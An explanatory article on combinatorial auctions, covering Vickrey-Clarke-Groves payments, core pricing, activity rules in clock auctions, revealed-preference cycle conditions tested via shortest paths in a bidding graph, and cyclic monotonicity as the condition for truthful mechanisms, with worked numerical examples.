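# Revealed-Preference Constraints and Truthful Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions

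## Package bidding and the incentive to misreport values

A combinatorial auction is an auction of several items at once in which bidders may bid on packages, which are sets of items that a bidder wins or loses as a whole. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum to telephone companies and to buy bus services and school meals, and manufacturers use them to buy transport and materials. A seller who wants the items to go to the bidders who value them most has to learn those values, but bidders often do better by hiding them. Revealed-preference constraints are rules that address part of this problem by rejecting any bid that contradicts what the bidder's earlier bids implied about her values.

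Package bidding was in use by November 1922, when bidders at a sale of 70 residence sites in Alameda, California, could bid on single sites or on the whole. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, report that the winning bids on single parcels totaled $164,243.50, and that after an appeal the seller accepted $350,000 for everything. Economists did not treat such auctions formally until 1982, when Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin proposed one for airport runway slots. An airline needs a take-off slot at one airport and a landing slot at another, and neither is useful alone.

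### Packages and values

Items are complements for a bidder if she would pay more for them together than the sum of what she would pay for each alone. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, give the example of a left shoe and a right shoe. Items are substitutes if she would pay less for them together than that sum, as with two tickets to the same performance.

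Bidding on items one by one is risky when the items are complements. A company that gains from holding licences in both New York and Washington may bid more for the New York licence than it is worth alone, lose Washington to a rival, and still have to pay for New York. Ausubel and Baranov (2014), in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, count removing this "exposure problem" among the main advantages of package bids.

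A bidder's valuation is a function v that gives the most she would pay for each package. For two items A and B, it consists of three numbers, v(A), v(B) and v(AB), and winning nothing has value zero. The standard theory assumes that valuations are private, so a bidder's values would not change if she learned her rivals' estimates. It also assumes that bidders have no spending limits and that utility is quasi-linear, so a bidder who wins package S and pays p gets utility v(S) − p.

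### A Vickrey auction worked through

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a payment rule under which bidders do best to report their values honestly. Clarke and Groves later supplied the pieces that extend it to packages, hence the name Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, mechanism. Each bidder submits a sealed report of her valuation. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner her Vickrey payment, the loss that her presence causes the other bidders:

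payment of bidder n = (highest total value the others could reach without n) − (total value the others get in the chosen allocation)

Both terms come from the other bidders' reports. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 8 and has no use for B, bidder 2 values B at 7 and has no use for A, and bidder 3 values the two together at 10 and either one alone at 0. All three report truthfully. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 creates 15 in value, while giving both to bidder 3 creates 10.

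| Bidder | Others' best total without her | Others' total with her | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wins A) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 (wins B) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 (wins nothing) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Bidder 1 cannot improve on her profit of 5. If she reports a value b above 3 for A, then b + 7 is still more than 10, so she still wins A and pays 3. If b is below 3, bidder 3 wins both items and bidder 1 gets nothing. Bidding for other packages does not help her either, because under the formula she would pay 10 for B alone, which is worth 0 to her, or 10 for the pair, which is worth 8. If her true value for A were 2, exaggerating it to 4 would win her A at a price of 3, a loss of 1.

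The argument holds for any number of items and bidders, and Ausubel and Milgrom give a short proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. A bidder's profit is her true value for what she wins, plus the others' reported value in the chosen allocation, minus a term she cannot affect. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of her reported value and the others'. If she reports truthfully, this allocation also maximises her profit, so no other report can lead to a better one for her. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever her rivals do.

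Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a Vickrey auction when bidders have quasi-linear utility, but it may not be when their budgets are limited. Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a bidder who values one spectrum licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but can bid at most $1.2 billion. A second bidder values a single licence at $800 million, and a third values one at either $1.1 billion or nothing. The first bidder does not know which. Without the limit, she would bid truthfully and pay $800 million in either case, which she can afford. With the limit, she has to bid $1.2 billion for the pair, and her best bid for a single licence is below $400 million if the third bidder bids nothing and above $800 million if he bids $1.1 billion. No bid meets both conditions, so she has no dominant strategy.

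### Low revenue and the core

In the example with values of 8, 7 and 10, the seller collects 3 + 2 = 5, although bidder 3 would have paid up to 10 for the same two items. The seller and bidder 3 would both gain by cancelling the result and trading at a price of, say, 7. An outcome is in the core if no group made up of the seller and some of the bidders could do better by trading among themselves. This means that the profits of any such group must add up to at least the highest total value the group could create on its own. The seller and bidder 3 could create a value of 10, but their profits in the auction are only 5 and 0, so the Vickrey outcome is outside the core.

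With these bidders, core payments must add up to at least 10, with bidder 1 paying between 3 and 8 and bidder 2 between 2 and 7. Each winner's Vickrey payment is the lowest that winner pays at any point in the core, which Ausubel and Milgrom prove in general. But the two winners cannot both pay their lowest amounts, because those add up to only 5.

Complements cause the shortfall. If bidder 3 valued each item separately at 5, and the pair still at 10, bidders 1 and 2 would pay 5 each and the outcome would be in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the outcome is in the core whenever items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a rise in one item's price never lowers anyone's demand for another. If even one bidder violates this condition, the outcome falls outside the core for some values of the other bidders. In their starkest example, one bidder offers $2 billion for two licences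 together, two others offer $2 billion each for one licence, and the seller receives nothing.

Revenue can also fall when someone bids more. If bidder 2 raises her bid for B from 7 to 10, she still pays 2, but bidder 1's payment drops from 3 to zero. Losing bidders can exploit this together. If bidders 1 and 2 had values of only 4 and 3, they should lose, but by bidding 10 each they would win both items for free.

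One response is to charge winners the core payments closest to their Vickrey payments. Here those charges are 5.5 and 4.5. A winner's own bid can then affect what she pays, but some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Ausubel and Milgrom show that, under weak assumptions, the VCG mechanism is the only sealed-bid design that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, always allocates efficiently and neither charges nor pays losers.

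### Paying one's own bid

Charging winners what they bid, the obvious remedy for low revenue, gives them a reason to bid less than their values. If bidder 1 bid her full value of 8, she would gain nothing by winning. If she expects bids of 7 and 10 from the others, she does best to bid slightly more than 3. Bidder 2, expecting 8 and 10, does best to bid slightly more than 2. If both do this, their bids total little more than 5, bidder 3 wins with 10, and the auction creates a value of 10 instead of the possible 15.

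Understating values does not always misallocate the items. When bidders are alike and all shade their bids in the same way, the bidder with the highest value still bids the most. But a related incentive, to ask for less than one wants, appears when all winners pay the same price for identical units. In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) work out a case with two units and two bidders. Each bidder has the same value v for each unit, with v drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 for each bidder, and the price of both units is the highest losing bid. In one equilibrium, each bidder bids v for her first unit and zero for her second.

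In this equilibrium, each bidder bids zero for a second unit. Raising that bid slightly makes her more likely to win two units, but it also raises the price of the unit she would win anyway. With values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, her expected profit changes by (v − 100)/100 per unit of increase in the bid, which is negative for every v below 100. Each bidder therefore takes one unit at a price of zero, and the expected total value is 100. Giving both units to the bidder who values them more would raise it to 133.33. The same auction also has an efficient equilibrium, but it disappears once the second unit is worth less to a bidder than the first. Under Vickrey payments, truthful bidding is an equilibrium in both cases. Most of these results carry over to rising-price auctions in which similar items sell at similar prices. In those auctions, a bidder reduces demand by dropping items early,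 before the prices of the rest climb.

### Rising prices and late bids

Low revenue is one reason why sellers seldom run a sealed Vickrey auction for packages. Another is that a bidder who reports truthfully must put a value on every possible package. Ten different items make 1,023 packages, and twenty make more than a million. The economists Levin and Skrzypacz note that people often regard the Vickrey auction as impractical for this reason. Identical items reduce the count, though not always by enough. Canada's auction of 2,500 MHz spectrum, for example, offered 318 licences in 106 categories. Bidders may also dislike disclosing their true maximum, and the public has sometimes been outraged to learn that a winner of government assets paid far less than it had bid.

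An ascending auction reduces the work of valuing packages. The auctioneer announces a price for every item, each bidder names the package she wants at those prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of each item in excess demand. A bidder can concentrate on the packages that look attractive at current prices and ignore those that have clearly become too expensive. She also learns from price changes where competition is strong, so she can focus on valuing the packages she still has a chance of winning.

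All of this requires early bids to reflect real demand, but a bidder has good reason to hold hers back. Bidding in an early round pushes up the prices of the items she wants and shows her rivals which items those are. If she can bid as she likes at the end, she loses nothing by waiting. Practitioners call this tactic the "snake in the grass", and on eBay, where it is common, it is called sniping. If everyone waits, the early prices reflect nobody's demand, and as Ausubel and Baranov observe, the auction effectively becomes a sealed-bid auction.

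Activity rules are meant to prevent bidders from misreporting their values. *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2020) defines them as constraints that limit a bidder's later bids based on her past ones. Simple versions use only the quantity she bids for, while revealed-preference versions use which packages she chose and at what prices.

These activity rules have mattered most in the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), which grew out of a design that Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom (2005) proposed in *The Clock-Proxy Auction*. It has two main stages. In the clock rounds, prices rise and each bidder names one package per round, until demand no longer exceeds supply for any item. In the final sealed round, bidders may raise their earlier bids and add bids on other packages, at amounts they choose. The auctioneer then pools the bids from both stages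 and finds the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. Winners usually pay the core payments nearest to the Vickrey payments. Governments have used CCAs to sell spectrum worth billions of dollars, including in the Netherlands in 2012, Britain in 2013 and Canada in 2014. Since the final sealed round affects both who wins and what they pay, bidders may wait until then to bid seriously, so activity rules for a CCA must also cover that round.

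### Truthful, straightforward and rationalisable bidding

Running an auction over several rounds weakens the incentive guarantee that any payment rule can provide. Suppose bidder 3 plans to bid up to 20 for both items if bidder 1 bids in the first round, and not to bid otherwise. Bidder 1 then does better by not bidding in the first round, so truthful bidding is no longer her best response to every strategy the others might use. The usual aim is therefore an ex post equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no bidder would gain by deviating, whatever the valuations, as long as the others keep to theirs. Bidder 3's plan does not rule out truthful bidding as such an equilibrium, because the plan is not itself truthful.

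Harsha, Barnhart and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Activity Rules for Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, distinguish between straightforward, truthful and rationalisable bidding. A bidder bids straightforwardly if in every round she bids for a package that maximises value minus price under one fixed valuation, which may be invented. She bids truthfully if that valuation is her real one. A record of bids is rationalisable (Harsha and colleagues say "consistent") if at least one valuation would explain it as straightforward bidding. Rationalisability is a property of the record alone, so a bidder who started without knowing her values, or changed her mind between rounds, can still leave a rationalisable record.

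For example, a bidder might want only one item and value A at 8 and B at 6. Both items cost 3 in the first round, and in the second A costs 6 while B still costs 3. If she bids truthfully, she chooses A first, for a profit of 5 rather than 3, and then B, for a profit of 3 rather than 2. If she pretends that A is worth 12 to her, she chooses A both times, which is straightforward but untruthful. If she chooses B first and A second, no valuation can explain her choices, because the first implies that B is worth at least as much to her as A, and the second implies that A is worth at least 3 more than B. The auctioneer can reject those choices without knowing her real values. He can't reject two choices of A on the same grounds, because an honest bidder who valued A at 12 and B at 6 would have made them too.

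## What a bidder's choices reveal about her values

A single bid already limits what a bidder's valuation can be. Write a package as a list of quantities x, the item prices as a list p, and the package's cost as p·x, which is each quantity times its price, added up. If a straightforward bidder asks for x at prices p, then x must give her at least as much profit as every other package y:

v(x) − p·x ≥ v(y) − p·y

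Rearranging gives v(y) − v(x) ≤ p·(y − x), so the extra value of y over x is no more than its extra cost. The bid limits the difference between the two values but doesn't determine either one. Comparing x with the empty package, which costs nothing and is worth nothing, gives the only absolute bound, v(x) ≥ p·x.

The earlier bidder, who wants one of two items, chooses A when both cost 3, then B when A costs 6 and B still costs 3. Her first bid implies v(B) − v(A) ≤ 0, and her second implies v(A) − v(B) ≤ 3. So A is worth between 0 and 3 more to her than B. Her real values are 8 for A and 6 for B, and the difference of 2 falls within that range.

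### Comparing two bids

Suppose a bidder asks for x_s at prices p_s in one round and for x_t at prices p_t in another. If one valuation explains both bids, then

v(x_s) − p_s·x_s ≥ v(x_t) − p_s·x_t

v(x_t) − p_t·x_t ≥ v(x_s) − p_t·x_s

Adding the two lines cancels all the values, which the auctioneer does not know, and leaves only prices and quantities, which he does:

(p_t − p_s)·(x_t − x_s) ≤ 0

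This is the pairwise condition. Between the two rounds, the price of the package she moved to must not have risen by more than the price of the package she left. If only one item's price has risen, she can't ask for more of that item than she did before. Economists call this the law of demand.

The bidder above passes because the dot product of the price change, (3, 0), and her quantity change, (−1, 1), is −3. If she had chosen B first and then A, the product would be +3 and she would fail. An auctioneer can use this condition as an activity rule by rejecting any new bid that violates it when compared with an earlier one.

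### Chains of bids

Two bids can be compatible with each other and still clash once a third comes in. To catch such clashes, take any k bids from the record, in any order, and write down what each implies about the next:

v(x_2) − v(x_1) ≤ p_1·(x_2 − x_1)

v(x_3) − v(x_2) ≤ p_2·(x_3 − x_2)

and so on, until the last bid, which is compared with the first. Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to zero. The right-hand sides must therefore add up to at least zero:

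p_1·(x_2 − x_1) + p_2·(x_3 − x_2) + … + p_k·(x_1 − x_k) ≥ 0

This is the cycle condition, and with k = 2 it is the pairwise condition again. It can also be interpreted in terms of money. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, describe a consumer who buys the package (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and the package (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). She pays 5 each time, but would have paid 4 each time if she had bought the packages in the opposite order. A trader who knew her plans could buy each package for 4, sell it to her for 5, and end up 2 richer with no change in stock. Economists call this a money pump. The cycle condition holds exactly when no reshuffling of a record's packages among its price lists would lower the total cost. The same arithmetic applies to bids in clock rounds, although these are not purchases, so nobody could actually take a bidder's money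 this way.

### Consumers with budgets

Economists first worked out conditions of this kind for consumers with a fixed budget. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that a consumer who buys x when she could have afforded y reveals a preference for x over y, and that she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) recount in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* that Samuelson thought this weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function from the purchases. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that it wasn't, because preferences can also form a cycle through three or more packages, and he proposed a strong axiom that rules out cycles of any length.

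Houthakker considered a consumer with a single best choice at every price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat studied a finite list of purchases and allowed ties. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) states all three axioms as bans on cycles, which makes them easy to compare with the cycle condition.

| Condition | What it forbids |
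|---|---|
| Weak axiom (WARP) | Two different packages, each affordable when the consumer chose the other |
| Strong axiom (SARP) | A circle of packages, not all the same, each affordable when she chose the one before it |
| Generalised axiom (GARP) | A circle in which each package was affordable when she chose the one before it, and at least one was strictly cheaper |
| Cycle condition (quasi-linear utility) | A circle in which the cost differences add up to less than zero |

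Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it. The function must rule out satiation, meaning that some package close to any given one is always better. Without this proviso, a consumer who was indifferent between all packages could have made any purchases at all. The proof looks for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t for every purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

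u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

The number λ_t is the value to the consumer of an extra unit of money at purchase t. In Afriat's theorem, it can vary from one purchase to the next. With quasi-linear utility, money is always worth the same, so every λ_t equals 1, and the inequalities become the bounds on value differences that a straightforward bidder's choices imply.

Sákovics (2013), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, uses two choices to show how much it matters whether money is worth the same to a consumer each time she buys. She buys B when A costs 1 and B costs 3. Then the price of B falls to 2, and she buys A. Her purchases satisfy GARP because she may have had less than 2 to spend the second time. Equivalently, money may have been worth at least twice as much to her then. If money is worth the same to her both times, her first choice implies that B is worth at least 2 more than A,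 and her second implies that it is worth at most 1 more, so the cycle condition fails, by −2 + 1 = −1.

The cycle condition is stricter than GARP, so every record that meets it also satisfies GARP. Writers on auctions often call the cycle condition "GARP" as well, which can mislead readers who know the term from consumer theory.

Quasi-linear utility also removes a complication that arises when goods come in whole units. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, consider a consumer who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). She picks the more expensive good both times, which violates GARP. But if she likes the two goods equally, has 3 to spend and can't buy fractions, her choices aren't mistakes, because she couldn't have bought anything with the 1 she would have saved. A quasi-linear bidder values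 the money she doesn't spend, so the same choices would be mistakes for her. The cycle condition therefore applies to indivisible licences without adjustment.

Sákovics argues that it is reasonable to assume money keeps the same value to a consumer over short periods, since what she spends in one market is small next to her lifetime wealth. Castillo and Freer (2021), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, tested this assumption, called quasi-linearity, on 65 students, each of whom chose from 20 menus that offered different pay for different amounts of data entry. Some utility function could explain the choices of 77 percent of the students, and 86 percent of those also passed the quasi-linear test. These results are encouraging, but the students earned about $15 each on average, and the assumption may not hold for a telephone company that must borrow billions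 to buy spectrum.

### The bidding graph

Checking every possible cycle one by one would be hopeless, since the number of cycles grows exponentially with the number of bids. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP*, turn the problem into one about distances in a network, which they call the bidding graph. Each package is a point. From every package x_s that the bidder has bid on, an arc runs to every other package x_t, with length

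p_s·(x_t − x_s)

The arc's length is the extra cost of x_t over x_s at the prices at which she chose x_s, so v(x_t) can exceed v(x_s) by at most this amount. If she bid for x_s in several rounds, the length is the smallest extra cost across those rounds, because that gives the tightest bound. Lengths can be negative. The sum in the cycle condition is the total length of the arcs in a cycle.

The central result is that a record of bids is rationalisable exactly when its bidding graph has no cycle of negative length. The addition above shows that rationalisable bids have no such cycle. If a valuation explains the bids, every arc is at least as long as the difference in value between its ends, and these differences add up to zero around a cycle, so the cycle's length cannot be negative.

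For the other direction, suppose that no cycle has negative length. Pick any package r that the bidder has bid on, and let d(x) be the length of the shortest path from r to x. Such a path exists because going round a loop can never shorten a journey. (With a negative cycle, one could go round for ever and make the distance as low as one liked.) Now consider two packages x_s and x_t from the record. One way to reach x_t is to take the shortest path to x_s and then the arc from x_s to x_t, so

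d(x_t) ≤ d(x_s) + p_s·(x_t − x_s)

Rearranging gives

d(x_s) − p_s·x_s ≥ d(x_t) − p_s·x_t

If we take the distances as the bidder's values, the package x_s that she bid on at prices p_s was at least as profitable at those prices as any other package in the record. This holds for every bid, so these values are consistent with all her bids.

Some distances may be zero or negative, which would mean that the bidder had asked for packages at a loss. Adding the same constant to every distance fixes this without changing any comparison. If the bidder has at some point bid for nothing at all, the record includes the empty package, and the paths should start there. This gives the empty package a value of zero and makes the constant unnecessary.

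The packages she never bid on also need values. Harsha and colleagues give each one the value of the most valuable package it contains that she did bid on, or zero if it contains none. The larger package costs at least as much as the one inside it and is worth no more, so it never gives her a higher surplus than the package she chose.

In the example with items A and B, the arc from A to B has length 0 and the arc from B to A has length 3, so the only cycle has length 3 and the bids are rationalisable. Shortest paths from A give both items the value 0, and adding 3 makes both worth 3. Starting from B and adding 3 gives values of 6 for A and 3 for B. Both pairs of values are consistent with her bids, but neither is her real valuation.

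The cycle condition is older than its use in auctions. Castillo and Freer trace it to Rockafellar's 1970 work on convex analysis, where it is called cyclical monotonicity, and credit Rochet (1987) and Brown and Calsamiglia (2007) with linking it to quasi-linear utility. Brown and Calsamiglia's version assumed concave utility, roughly that each extra unit adds less than the last, which is an awkward assumption for bidders with complements. The shortest-path argument needs neither this assumption nor a separate price for each item. If the auctioneer prices whole packages, the arc length is the difference between two package prices, and the same proof works.

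Fostel and colleagues explain Afriat's theorem with the same kind of graph. GARP rules out only "obviously negative" cycles, those in which no arc is positive and at least one is negative. By the theorem, if GARP holds, one can multiply all the arcs leaving each point t by a positive number, λ_t, so that no negative cycle of any kind remains. A quasi-linear bidder's arcs cannot be rescaled this way because they are measured in money, which is worth the same to her in every round.

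### Which packages need checking, and how long it takes

With twenty different items, the full graph has more than a million points, but nearly all of them are irrelevant. An arc leaves a package only if the bidder's choices imply that it was her best option at some prices, which requires that she bid on it. A package she never bid on has only incoming arcs, so no cycle can pass through it, and the auctioneer can drop it from the graph.

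The remaining graph has at most one point per round, and Boodaghians and Vetta note that a spectrum auction has a few hundred rounds at most. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths with negative lengths, either finds the distances or detects a negative cycle. The number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of rounds T. For 200 rounds, that is about 8 million steps, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second.

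Harsha and colleagues formulate the same test as a linear program. The unknowns are the values of the packages in the record, of which there are at most T. There is one inequality for every ordered pair of bids, and the solver determines whether any values satisfy them all. The two methods always agree, but Boodaghians and Vetta favour the graph because a bidder can see which of her earlier bids rule out a new one, which she cannot learn from a solver that returns only "infeasible". The average arc length in the worst cycle can also measure how far an inconsistent record is from being rationalisable.

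### Three bids that pass in pairs and fail together

Does the cycle condition catch anything that the pairwise condition misses? Harsha and colleagues show that it does with three bids on two kinds of item. The bidder asks for (2, 0) at prices (0, 0), for (1, 2) at prices (1, 0), and for (0, 2) at prices (1, 1). The arcs of her bidding graph have these lengths:

| From | to (2, 0) | to (1, 2) | to (0, 2) |
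|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), chosen at (0, 0) | – | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2), chosen at (1, 0) | 1 | – | −1 |
| (0, 2), chosen at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | – |

The round trip between (2, 0) and (1, 2) has length 0 + 1 = 1. The round trip between (1, 2) and (0, 2) has length −1 + 1 = 0, and the one between (2, 0) and (0, 2) has length 0 + 0 = 0. None of these lengths is negative, so all three pairwise comparisons pass. But the trip from (2, 0) to (1, 2) to (0, 2) and back to (2, 0) has length 0 − 1 + 0 = −1.

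Her three choices imply contradictory values. When everything was free, she chose (2, 0), so it is worth at least as much to her as (1, 2). She then paid 1 more for (1, 2) than (0, 2) would have cost, so (1, 2) is worth at least 1 more than (0, 2). Finally, she chose (0, 2) when (2, 0) cost the same, so (0, 2) is worth at least as much as (2, 0). Together, these imply that (2, 0) is worth at least 1 more than itself.

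The first-round prices need not be zero. If the auctioneer had started both items at 10 and raised them by the same steps, individual arcs would have different lengths, but every cycle would have the same length as before because it starts and ends at the same package.

The example uses two kinds of item, the fewest that allow it. Harsha and colleagues prove that with identical items at a common price, any record that meets the pairwise condition is rationalisable. In that case, the condition means that a bidder can't ask for more units as the price rises. For consumers with budgets, by contrast, the weak axiom implies GARP even with two goods, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, and longer circles matter only with three or more. An auctioneer who sells different items and checks bids only in pairs will therefore let through some records that no valuation can explain.

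### Many valuations for one record

A record that passes the full test usually fits a whole range of valuations. Suppose that the bidder who chose A at prices (3, 3) and B at prices (6, 3) drops out when prices reach (9, 7). Her record then implies

- v(A) is between 3 and 9,
- v(B) is between 3 and 7,
- A is worth between 0 and 3 more than B.

Values of 3 and 3 fit her choices, as do 9 and 7 and her real values of 8 and 6. Before she dropped out, her choices put no upper limit on her values, because adding 100 to both would have changed none of those choices. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that a rationalisable record always has a lowest valuation that fits it. They also prove that a highest one exists for the packages in the record once something, such as dropping out, limits the value of at least one of them. Both valuations can be computed using shortest paths.

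The bids constrain the values of packages that are not in the record even less. If A is worth 8 and B is worth 6, the pair could be worth anything from 8 to 11. It is worth at least 8 because owning B as well does her no harm, and at most 11 because she turned down the pair when it cost only 3 more than A. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into the utility function that Afriat's construction produces. If every arc in the graph is positive, the construction can rank the purchased packages in any order.

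This uncertainty can affect what other bidders pay. In the Vickrey example, bidder 3 valued A and B together at 10. The winners paid 3 and 2 if neither item alone was worth anything to her, but 5 each if each item was worth 5. Suppose that in an auction with rising prices she asks for the pair at prices (2, 2) and (4, 4), then drops out at (6, 6). She would bid this way under either valuation. The auctioneer needs her values for the single items to compute the payments, but cannot learn them from any test of her bids.

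## Revealed preference as a condition on truthful mechanisms

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder reports her valuation once, so the auctioneer has no earlier bids to compare the report with. Similar inequalities apply, but they constrain the auctioneer's allocation rule, which determines who gets which package for every set of reports. If the rule violates them, no payments can make truthful bidding a dominant strategy.

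### A menu at prices the bidder cannot change

Given her rivals' reports, if two of a bidder's possible reports would win her the same package at different prices, she would never send the one with the higher price, even if it were true. In a truthful auction, therefore, the price she pays can depend only on her rivals' reports and the package she wins. Her rivals' reports in effect set a menu, with one price for each package she could win. The auction must also give her the package on the menu that is most profitable according to her report, because otherwise she would gain by misreporting to win a better one.

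In the Vickrey auction with values of 8, 7 and 10, bidder 1's menu is A for 3, B for 10, the pair for 10, or nothing for 0, and A is her best choice. She has no such menu when winners pay their own bids, because she can lower the price of A by bidding less for it.

The argument also works in reverse. If an auctioneer computes each bidder's menu from the other bidders' reports alone and gives everyone her best choice, nobody can gain by lying. But the choices have to be compatible. If he offers a single item at a price of 5 to two bidders who value it at 8 and 7, both will choose it, and only one can have it. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, point out that a designer who starts from payments must check, for every combination of reports, that the auction does not allocate more units than are available.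 They start instead from an allocation rule, which never over-allocates, and ask whether any payments would make it truthful.

### Comparing two reports

Suppose a bidder wins package x if she reports valuation v and package y if she reports valuation w, and that these packages cost p(x) and p(y) on her menu. Neither report may be a profitable lie for a bidder whose true valuation is the other one, so

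v(x) − p(x) ≥ v(y) − p(y)

w(y) − p(y) ≥ w(x) − p(x)

Adding the two lines cancels the prices and leaves

w(y) − w(x) ≥ v(y) − v(x)

Bikhchandani and colleagues call this condition weak monotonicity. If a bidder changes her report from v to w and her allocation changes from x to y, then the extra value of y over x must be at least as high under w as under v. With a single item, this means that a bidder who wins at one value must also win at any higher value. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that any single-item allocation rule that meets this condition can be made truthful with suitable payments.

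Weak monotonicity rules out some appealing ways of allocating objects. In their *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (2006), Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that gives one object to each of two people to maximize the lower of their two values. Suppose person 2 values object a at 1 and object b at 2. If person 1 values them at 4 and 10, she gets a, because the lower value is then 2 rather than 1. If she values them at 0.5 and 2, she gets b, because the lower value is then 1 rather than 0.5. So she gets b when it is worth 1.5 more to her than a, but not when it is worth 6 more. No prices can make her report truthfully in both cases, because b would have to cost at least 6 more than a and also at most 1.5 more.

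Because every truthful mechanism must be weakly monotone, researchers also use this condition to prove limits on what such mechanisms can achieve. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that when n machines with privately known speeds share a set of jobs, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than n times the shortest possible. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) proves this by reasoning about weakly monotone rules.

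### Cycles of reports and shortest paths

Reports, like bids in clock rounds, can pass every pairwise comparison and still be incompatible as a group. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three possible valuations, each of which can be read as values for one and two units of the same item.

| Valuation | Value of one unit | Value of two units | What the rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
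| v₁ | 55 | 70 | nothing |
| v₂ | 60 | 85 | one unit |
| v₃ | 40 | 75 | two units |

The rule is weakly monotone because, in each pair of bidders, the one who gets more units values the extra units more. The bidder who gets one unit values it at 60, compared with 55 for the bidder who gets nothing. The bidder who gets two units values them at 75 together, compared with 70 for the bidder who gets nothing. The bidder who gets two units values the second unit at 35, compared with 25 for the bidder who gets one.

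Yet no prices make truthful bidding optimal for all three valuations. If a bidder who gets no units pays zero, one unit must cost at least 55, or a bidder with valuation v₁ would claim to have v₂. Two units must cost at least 25 more than one, or a bidder with v₂ would claim to have v₃. Two units therefore cost at least 80, but they are worth only 75 to a bidder with v₃, who would rather claim to have v₁ and get no units.

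The condition that catches this case is cyclic monotonicity. Take any list of possible valuations v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be the packages that the rule assigns to them. Then

[v₂(x₂) − v₂(x₁)] + [v₃(x₃) − v₃(x₂)] + … + [v₁(x₁) − v₁(xₖ)] ≥ 0

When k = 2, this inequality is weak monotonicity. Rochet (1987), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context*, proved that payments can make a rule truthful if and only if the rule satisfies the inequality for every such list, whatever the rivals report. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), Rochet recalls that Rockafellar, whose earlier result the theorem extends, was visiting Paris at the time and encouraged the work.

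Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, present the proof as a problem about distances. Each possible valuation is a point in a network, and the arc from v_s to v_t has length

v_t(x_t) − v_t(x_s)

This is how much more a bidder with valuation v_t values her own package than the one assigned to v_s. The price of x_t can exceed the price of x_s by at most this amount; otherwise she would report v_s. As with the bidding graph, a cycle of negative length means that the constraints have no solution, so no suitable prices exist. In the example, the cycle from v₁ to v₃ to v₂ and back to v₁ has length 75 − 25 − 55 = −5.

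If no cycle is negative, the auctioneer can set the price of each package to the length of the shortest path from a valuation at which the bidder wins nothing to one at which the bidder wins that package. The proof is the same as the one that derived a valuation from the bidding graph, with prices in place of values.

If the value of two units under v₃ rises from 75 to 82, the cycle that had negative length now has length 82 − 25 − 55 = 2, and the rule becomes implementable, meaning that some payments make it truthful. The shortest path from v₁ to v₃ is the direct one, with length 82. The shortest path from v₁ to v₂ goes through v₃ and has length 82 − 25 = 57, compared with 60 for the direct arc. The auctioneer therefore charges 57 for one unit and 82 for two. If he charged 60 for one unit, a bidder with v₂ would make no profit on it and would claim to have v₃, since two units would give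 her a profit of 85 − 82 = 3.

Other prices would work too, such as 55 and 80. The shortest paths give the highest prices that work, and so the lowest profits the seller can leave to the bidders. Rochet shows that such a lowest profit exists for every valuation whenever the rule is implementable and truthful bidders must not lose by taking part. In this example, the lowest profit is 3 for a bidder with v₂ and zero for a bidder with either of the other two valuations.

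The theorem does not depend on private values. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) proves a version for bidders whose values depend on what their rivals know. Truthful reporting is then an ex post equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy.

### The same test with values and prices exchanged

Rochet noted "interesting analogies between the Implementation Problem and Revealed Preference Theory" in 1987. An auctioneer checking a bidder's record knows the prices and looks for values, whereas a designer checking an allocation rule considers the valuations a bidder might report and looks for prices.

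| | Record of clock bids | Allocation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Prices, and the package chosen at each | Possible valuations, and the package assigned to each |
| Unknown | Values that explain the choices | Prices that make truthful reports optimal |
| Arc length | Difference in price between two packages | Difference in value between two packages |
| Shortest paths | A valuation that fits the bids | Payments that make the rule truthful |
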